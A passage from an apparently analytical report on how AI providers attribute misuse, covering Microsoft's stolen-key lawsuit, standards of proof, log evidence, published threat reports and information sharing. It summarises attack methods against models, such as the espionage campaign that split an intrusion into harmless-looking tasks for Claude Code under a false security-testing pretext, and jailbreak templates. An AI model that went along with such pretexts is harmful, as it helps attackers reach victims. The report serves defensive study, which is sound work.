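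When the court unsealed the case in January 2025, members of the network began accusing one another. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) shows forum posts about the real name of a member called "Fiz", with a link to a LinkedIn profile. Suspected members also emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others, and some posted the lawyers' personal details online.

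Such tips are useful leads but weak evidence, because the people who sent them had an obvious reason to shift the blame. Microsoft said it identified the defendants through "investigation and discovery". Discovery lets a party to a lawsuit demand records from others, which can include the companies that host a website. A provider can't do that just by investigating its own accounts. Microsoft did not publicly say which records confirmed each name.

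### What Microsoft asked for and how the case ended

Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on 27 February, named four people, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It left out a suspect in Illinois whom Microsoft had also identified. Microsoft temporarily dropped its civil claims against that person to avoid complications if prosecutors brought criminal charges. Microsoft said it was preparing referrals to law enforcement in the US and abroad.

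Microsoft's claims included computer fraud, racketeering, misuse of its trademark and interference with its customers' contracts. It also relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works, and argued that its Azure software was a copyrighted work. Damages for one of its claims under the Act would be $500,000 to $6.25 million, based on at least 2,500 violations at $200 to $2,500 each.

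The strongest parts of Microsoft's complaint concern stolen access rather than jailbreaking. Microsoft sued three of the unnamed users for using the stolen accounts even though, as far as it could tell, they had not made any images that broke its rules. The case is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to someone who jailbroke a model through an account they had paid for.

Replacing the stolen keys also did much to stop the defendants. The complaint says they would have kept using the keys beyond September 2024 if Microsoft hadn't cancelled and replaced them. The lawsuit came three months later and took away the website, which the defendants might otherwise have supplied with new keys.

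Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases up to June 2026, records the seizure but no judgment, arrest or conviction. It does record that an Egyptian court sentenced members of a phishing group to two to three years in prison in February 2026, after Microsoft seized the group's websites in November 2024. A seizure can therefore lead to criminal punishment, but only if a country's authorities can find the suspects and are willing to prosecute them.

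Civil cases against hackers abroad often end without a trial because the defendants never appear. In a separate case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia granted Microsoft a default judgment and a permanent injunction against two unidentified defendants (*Order*, 2021). A default judgment gives the plaintiff legal power over websites and other infrastructure, but it isn't a good test of whether the plaintiff identified the right people, because the court generally accepts factual claims that nobody has disputed.

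### Standards of proof

The evidence a case requires depends on what the police or court will do with it.

| Standard | Meaning | What it allows in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that suggest a crime, more than a hunch | A brief stop by the police |
| Probable cause | A fair probability, which can be below 50% | An arrest or a search warrant |
| Balance of probabilities (in the US, "preponderance of the evidence") | More likely than not | A judgment in most civil cases |
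| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable alternative explanation remains | A criminal conviction |

Only the balance of probabilities corresponds to a definite number, just over 50%. Courts have refused to fix a percentage for the others.

In the earlier example of two accounts that shared a template, a payment trace and a timing pattern, the probability of a common operator was 99.5% if the template was private and 44% if it was public. A 44% probability might still help the police get a warrant, and a search could establish whether the accounts shared an operator. A civil case that depended on the link would fail at that probability. Even at 99.5%, prosecutors might not secure a conviction, because they would also have to prove who the operator was, what that person did and what they intended.

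A high probability may also fail to prove a case if it comes only from counting. Suppose an attacker owns 60 accounts in a cluster of 100 and students own the other 40, with no way to tell them apart. Each account is more likely than not to be the attacker's, with a probability of 60%, but a provider that sued every account holder on that figure alone would be suing 40 innocent students. Courts are reluctant to accept such "naked statistical evidence" and want something that connects the particular defendant to the act, such as a payment or a message.

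### What makes a log usable as evidence

Someone who presents a log in court has to show that it is what they say it is. To help with this, an investigator can calculate a hash, like those used to match identical prompts, when copying the log and again before the trial. If the two hashes match, the copy hasn't changed in between. US federal rules let a qualified person certify this in writing instead of testifying. A match doesn't show that the log was accurate when it was recorded, so the provider also needs evidence that its recording system worked properly.

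The court may also want to know who handled the log and when, which lawyers call the chain of custody. According to Microsoft's complaint, its Azure OpenAI service stores each customer's prompts separately, and reviewers can open only flagged ones, using the request number, a secure computer and a manager's approval. These controls would help establish the chain of custody, and if Microsoft keeps records of the approvals, it can show who opened a conversation. Investigators also have to copy the logs before the provider's retention period ends.

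Even a perfect log may point to the wrong person, as Microsoft's records of the stolen keys would have done.

An expert who interprets the logs must be able to explain their method. Under the test from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), US federal judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it is wrong and whether specialists generally accept it. Methods for linking AI accounts would be hard to defend on several of these criteria, because most published error rates come from simulated campaigns. In 2025, a committee of the federal judiciary proposed holding machine-generated evidence to a similar standard when no expert presents it.

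A similarity score is weak evidence by itself because it doesn't show how many other people would score as highly. Suppose a defendant's known account and an anonymous account have a similarity of 0.92, and only one in 10,000 unrelated accounts would match the anonymous one so closely. On a service with a million accounts, about 100 unrelated ones would match it just as well. If the court knows only that one person on the service controls the anonymous account, the chance that it is the defendant is about 1 in 101. Telling a jury that the defendant has a one in 10,000 chance of being innocent would be a serious mistake, known as the prosecutor's fallacy.

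Keeping a classifier secret also prevents the defence from checking it for errors. A defendant who is a security researcher, for example, needs to know whether it flags researchers as readily as attackers. But if the provider explains the classifier in open court, it may help attackers avoid detection. Judges can limit this risk by letting only the defence's experts examine the system and ordering them not to disclose what they learn.

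Prosecutors may have to drop a case if they refuse to disclose how they identified the suspect. In *United States v. Michaud*, the FBI had used hacking software to identify visitors to a child abuse website, and the defence asked to examine the code. The government refused to hand over all of it, so the judge excluded the evidence in 2016, and prosecutors dropped the case the following year. A provider can reduce this risk by using its classifier only to find suspicious accounts, and building the case on the prompts, payment records and whatever the police find on the suspect's devices.

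## What published threat reports show and what providers share

Most of what the public knows about campaigns comes from threat reports that providers publish. But these reports don't have to meet any legal standard of proof, and nobody cross-examines the investigators.

### How the reports developed

In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had cut off five state-affiliated hacking groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used OpenAI's models mainly for research, translation and simple coding. OpenAI reported five influence operations that May. By October it had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year, according to *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024). *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes ten cases, ranging from fake job applications to comment spam.

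In the second half of 2026, OpenAI mostly published its cases separately, soon after acting on them. The first, published in early August, was a scam network in the Cambodian town of Poipet. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI banned the network's accounts and blocked new registrations. Later in August, OpenAI published a case on a Russian influence operation. In September it published one on the distillation campaign linked to Moonshot, and in October two on other influence operations.

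Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025. Its September 2026 report covers seven kinds of misuse, from cyberattacks to weapons development. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in January 2025 that state-backed groups were using Gemini to work faster but had gained no new abilities from it. In November 2025, it described malware that queried a language model while running. Google and Microsoft also investigate break-ins at other companies, so they can sometimes see both the attacker's prompts and the damage.

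The reports give different impressions of how much AI has changed attacks. CyberScoop summarised OpenAI's October 2025 findings as attackers adding AI to their existing methods, while Anthropic's 2026 cases include models that directed most of an attack. Both could be right, since each company described cases it selected from its own service.

### What a case study contains

Most case studies cover the same points, though in varying detail.

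| Part | Fake think tank (OpenAI, August 2026) | GTG-20006 (Anthropic, September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Accounts that "very likely originated in Russia" | A label and a possible link to Midnight Blizzard |
| Behaviour | Posts on five platforms to promote the think tank | Phishing, malware and theft of email |
| Effect | Mostly small audiences | More than 20 organisations among the targets |
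| Indicators | Names of the website and some Telegram channels | Malware names and a list of technical traces |
| Action | Bans | Bans, better safeguards and warnings to others |

Outsiders can check much of the think-tank case. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the website of the "International Burke Institute", which listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and ranked countries on a "sovereignty" index that favoured Russia. OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it examined under these experts' names had been copied from elsewhere. The site credited one article, on migration, to an Australian professor of food science. Anyone can compare the articles with the originals. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, also reported that researchers said the institute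 had falsely claimed them as experts.

The Russian origin is harder to check because only OpenAI holds the account records. The company said that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute, but it couldn't determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

### Rating influence operations

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation's material spreads. Ben Nimmo devised the scale, and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published it in 2020. Nimmo is now OpenAI's principal investigator, according to the company's event page *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI* (2025).

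| Category | How far the material spreads | OpenAI's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no spread to real communities | "Tech and Tariffs", June 2026 |
| 2 | Several platforms with little real sharing, or several communities on one platform | "Vague Focus" (low end) |
| 3 | Several platforms and several real communities | Burke Institute, August 2026 (low end) |
| 4 | Mainstream media | "Bogus Bylines", October 2026 |
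| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people | "Dark Clark", October 2026 |
| 6 | A government response or a call for violence | None so far |

None of the five influence operations in May 2024 scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The two in October 2026 were the first that OpenAI considered high-impact, according to Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026).

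The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Russian one, "Dark Clark", ran a supposed research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) that the centre's local employees did genuine research and apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

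The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior. These reports let OpenAI learn about work done without its models, but the operators may have exaggerated their success. OpenAI could check a claim that a newspaper had printed a false story by looking for the article, but it would be much harder to check whether the story had changed anyone's vote.

Ratings can also look too high in hindsight. In October 2024 OpenAI put a Russian operation in Category 3, largely because of its apparent "information partnerships". By August 2025 the operation's main X account for Africa had only 172 followers, and none of its posts seemed to have more than four retweets. In the "Vague Focus" case, OpenAI rated only the public part of the operation because it had too little evidence about the covert part.

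### A study of 832 banned accounts

Individual cases can't show what most attackers do. Guru and colleagues tried to describe a larger group, the 832 accounts mentioned earlier, which Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. For each account, Anthropic summarized what it had observed and matched the actions in the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue groups techniques, such as stealing passwords from a computer's memory, under 14 broader tactics.

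This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. Each account then received the risk score described earlier.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accounts that used AI to develop malware | 560 (67.3%) |
| Accounts that used it to hide files or code | 64.7% |
| Accounts that used it to move between computers inside a victim's network | 54 (6.5%) |
| Accounts that misused Claude Code | 80% |
| Median number of techniques per account | 16 |
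| Medium risk or higher, first six months | 33.5% |
| Medium risk or higher, second six months | 56.1% |

The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). The difference may be so small because the model supplies expertise that less skilled attackers lack.

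The 54 accounts that used AI to move through a network had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. But the score includes how the model helped and how much harm could result, so some of this difference may come from how the score is calculated. Guru and colleagues checked for one such problem by removing technical skill from the score, and the ranking of the accounts hardly changed.

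### Why the study can't show how common misuse is

Anthropic included only accounts that it had caught and knew enough about to map. Someone who asked for one piece of malware and left would probably not qualify, while someone who spent weeks attacking a network with Claude Code would leave plenty to map. This may be one reason 80% of the included accounts used Claude Code.

The rise in risk could have the same cause. Suppose 10,000 low-risk and 1,000 high-risk attackers use a service in each half of a year. In the first half, investigators catch and document 3% of the low-risk attackers (300) and 15% of the high-risk ones (150), so high-risk attackers make up 33% of the sample. In the second half, a better detector raises the rate for high-risk attackers to 38% (380), while the low-risk rate stays at 3%. High-risk attackers now make up 56% of the sample, although their share of all attackers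 hasn't changed.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also found attackers asking for more help inside networks they had already entered, with account discovery up 8.9% and phishing down 8.6%. A real change in behaviour could explain this, but so could better detection of activity inside networks.

The study's sample doesn't support one of its main findings, repeated in Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*, that the number of people using AI for cyberattacks is growing. Nobody can tell from the sample how many attackers Anthropic missed, and its size depends on how many cases investigators documented. The study also treats each account as one actor, though one operator may control several.

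To estimate how common misuse is, a provider would have to examine a random sample of accounts, including ones nobody suspected. If one account in 100,000 belonged to an attacker, a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. The provider could instead draw more of the sample from accounts its classifiers rated as suspicious, then adjust the estimate to correct for oversampling them. Reviewers would still miss attackers whose activity looked innocent.

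### The espionage report of November 2025

The espionage campaign that scored the maximum of 100 is the one described earlier, in which attackers split their work into harmless-looking tasks for Claude Code. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025 and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group broke into a small number of its roughly thirty targets. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, with humans stepping in at a few important decisions.

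The attackers told Claude they worked for a security company doing defensive testing. Anthropic said the sustained activity eventually triggered its detection systems. Over about ten days, investigators mapped the operation and banned accounts as they identified them. After linking the sessions, they found that the tasks were stages of an attack, from scanning a network to sorting stolen data. Anthropic did not publish the records it used to link the sessions, so outsiders couldn't assess whether it had done so correctly.

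Several security researchers objected that the report contained no indicators that defenders could search for. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, made this criticism and also suspected that existing security products would have detected the open-source tools the attackers used. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Tentler's objection is less convincing now that many kinds of attackers have used the same method.

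Beaumont's objection still applies to the original report. If the report had listed the attackers' domains and network addresses, a company could have searched its logs to learn whether the attackers had reached it. A match would have confirmed that the attacks took place, but not that Claude had carried them out.

The 80–90% figure is even harder to check, because it depends on work that Anthropic may not have seen. If its logs contained 900 actions by Claude and 100 by humans, Claude's share would be 90%. But if the attackers had also performed 500 actions with other tools, the true share would be 60%. Anthropic first reported that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, and later corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

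MITRE has since added the operation to its catalogue as a campaign. The entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, makes the case easier for defenders to use, but it doesn't independently confirm what happened. It cites Anthropic's report for details such as how the attackers searched for powerful accounts.

### Domains and addresses in the September 2026 report

Anthropic gave outsiders much more to work with in September 2026. It published the network addresses that the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates had used, the identifiers of their Telegram groups and the places they had sent stolen data. It also named a domain that one affiliate had used to impersonate the French national police.

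A hospital that found one of those addresses in its logs would have good reason to investigate. It would still need to check the dates, since the attackers may have rented the address for a week and somebody else may have used it afterwards.

Other cases in the same report are harder to check. Anthropic described GTG-10007 as Chinese-speaking operators who targeted roughly fifty organisations, and identified two of them as undergraduates in Hunan province. It said one had interned at a named security company, but listed no addresses or domains for the group. A victim would struggle to tell from this whether the group had attacked it.

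Even a good list can go out of date quickly. GTG-20006 used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware, and to rebuild the malware until they no longer detected it. A hash of the old file wouldn't match the rebuilt one. Descriptions of the group's methods, such as redirecting hotel guests to a fake update, should stay useful to defenders for longer.

### When one campaign uses several models

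A provider that investigates alone may see only part of a campaign. OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes a likely Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. OpenAI could see the prompts but not the finished videos. The companies that made the video models might have seen what looked like ordinary requests for news footage.

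OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also found that operators might use different models at different stages. Banning them from one model may therefore only move them to another. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe distillation software that automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks the first.

Stolen keys create a similar problem. A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic labels GTG-50020 tricked one AI vendor's testing system into revealing keys for several providers' models. The criminal used them to continue attacking the vendor and others, and tried the same approach on about thirty AI companies in four days. If the first provider to notice had warned the rest, the others could have cancelled the stolen keys to their models before the criminal used them.

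In 2025, such a warning from Microsoft led OpenAI to identify and disable an API key and the associated account. While investigating a break-in, Microsoft had found malware that used OpenAI's API as a hidden channel for commands. The account had hardly used OpenAI's models, so a monitor that looked only for harmful prompts would probably have missed it.

### The Forum and the September advisory

AI companies also exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the members agreed to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, attempts to exploit them and worrying new capabilities. These exchanges are private, so outsiders can't measure how often a warning leads another company to find the same operator.

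The US government took a more public approach to distillation. In an advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that the agencies listed the models each company had targeted. The agencies marked the advisory "TLP:CLEAR", a standard label that lets anyone pass it on, so a small provider outside the Forum could use its advice.

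The AI companies hold the request logs, so the advisory probably relies partly on their evidence. Counting it as a wholly separate confirmation would be a mistake, although the agencies may have had intelligence that no AI company has.

Its strongest claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Request logs alone can't establish this, because they show how much material a company collected but not how much of it went into training or how well the model would have performed without it.

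### What providers can exchange

The most useful information is often the most sensitive.

| Information | How another provider could use it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Domains and network addresses | Search login records | Innocent people may use the same ones |
| Hashes of malware | Find identical files | A small change to the file defeats them |
| Hash of a template's fixed wording | Find the same wording without receiving the text | One altered character defeats it |
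| The template itself | Search for reworded copies | It may be a working jailbreak |
| Email and payment details | Find accounts with the same owner | They are personal data |
| A description of the method | Look for similar behaviour | It takes more investigation |

Providers could also share the looser fingerprints that allow for small changes, but they would all have to calculate them the same way and agree on how similar two prompts must be to count as a match.

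A company that receives a list of accounts should treat them as leads to check. Suppose a provider shares 1,000 accounts and is right about 95% of them. The other 50 belong to innocent people. If those people also use four other services, and each service bans them without checking, the result is another 200 wrongful bans. The original provider might then take those bans as confirmation that it was right.

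### What holds sharing back

A hashed email address is still personal data under the GDPR if someone can work out whose it is. A company that receives the hash can do this by hashing its own customers' addresses and looking for matches, which is why providers exchange hashes. Phone numbers are even easier to recover, because an ordinary computer could hash every ten-digit number within hours. A provider therefore needs a legal basis for sharing these hashes, as it would for the original details.

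If the US Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, it lets a provider give account records to another company more freely than to the government. A provider could then tell a competitor which email address an operator used more easily than it could share the operator's prompts, though its own privacy policy might still forbid sharing either.

Competition law is a separate concern because the companies in the Forum are rivals. They could use talks about misuse to exchange prices or product plans, or agree to refuse the same customers. US competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity information were unlikely to break the law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave legal protection to companies that exchange technical signs of an attack, provided they remove unrelated personal details. Congress let the act lapse in October 2025, then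 revived it for a short period.

Sharing evidence of distillation is more delicate than sharing evidence of malware because the suspects compete with the companies sharing it. Three American laboratories that tell one another about fraudulent accounts and each decide for themselves what to do are protecting their services, but an agreement among them never to sell to a particular Chinese laboratory may look like a boycott.

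Attackers could also learn from a published jailbreak, or from an account of how the provider traced an operator. A provider can reduce both risks by warning other companies privately and releasing the details later. Secrecy becomes harder to justify once the weakness is fixed and the operators know the provider has caught them.

### Whom the companies choose to name

A provider has commercial and political reasons to publish some cases rather than others, most clearly when it reports on attacks against itself. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, likely from China, that used ChatGPT to criticise American technology policy. OpenAI linked them to a network on X that falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

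None of the accounts making that claim appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI linked them to the first group because they reposted material from that group, and because accounts from both groups quoted the same post within a few hours. X had also independently suspended the accounts that quoted it. This is reasonable evidence of coordination. But readers have to rely on OpenAI for the statement that the claims about user data were false, and OpenAI both knows most about its own security and has the most to lose from admitting a breach.

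The same June 2026 report covered accounts that blamed data centres for higher electricity prices. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* called this an attempt to manipulate a legitimate debate. OpenAI needs data centres, so it benefits if people associate opposition to them with China. SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* pointed to a Gallup poll in which more Americans opposed a data centre near them than a nuclear power plant. Chinese accounts are unlikely to explain that opposition, and OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread beyond its own activity.

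OpenAI anticipated some of this criticism in its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), acknowledging that the operators had exploited existing public concerns. The company said the case was significant because the operators were testing arguments against American AI infrastructure, even though they didn't seem to have changed public opinion. That is a fair reason to publish, as long as nobody uses the report to dismiss the many people who oppose data centres for their own reasons.

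Critics also suspected Anthropic's motives in November 2025. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open models out of existence. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta released open models. Anthropic says it publishes threat reports because it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its services. The reports include material that an advertiser would leave out, such as cases in which attackers stole data with Claude's help.

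Accusations against Chinese competitors need particular care. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) places OpenAI's claim about Moonshot in the context of rising tension between Washington and Beijing over AI. An American lab that accuses a Chinese rival may win customers and support for policies it prefers, and the rival can't easily prove it wrong. The accusation may still be true, but a company with this much to gain should publish more evidence than it would when accusing an anonymous scam network.

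The countries in the reports also reflect where the companies look. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in Russia or China, so people there break the rules just by using them and often need a VPN, which can attract attention. Someone running the same campaign from Ohio wouldn't stand out this way. OpenAI has reported operations from countries friendlier to the United States, including one from Israel in May 2024, but it doesn't publish a count of the cases it left out. A list of those cases by country and type of misuse, even without names, would help readers judge whether OpenAI applies the same standard to everyone.
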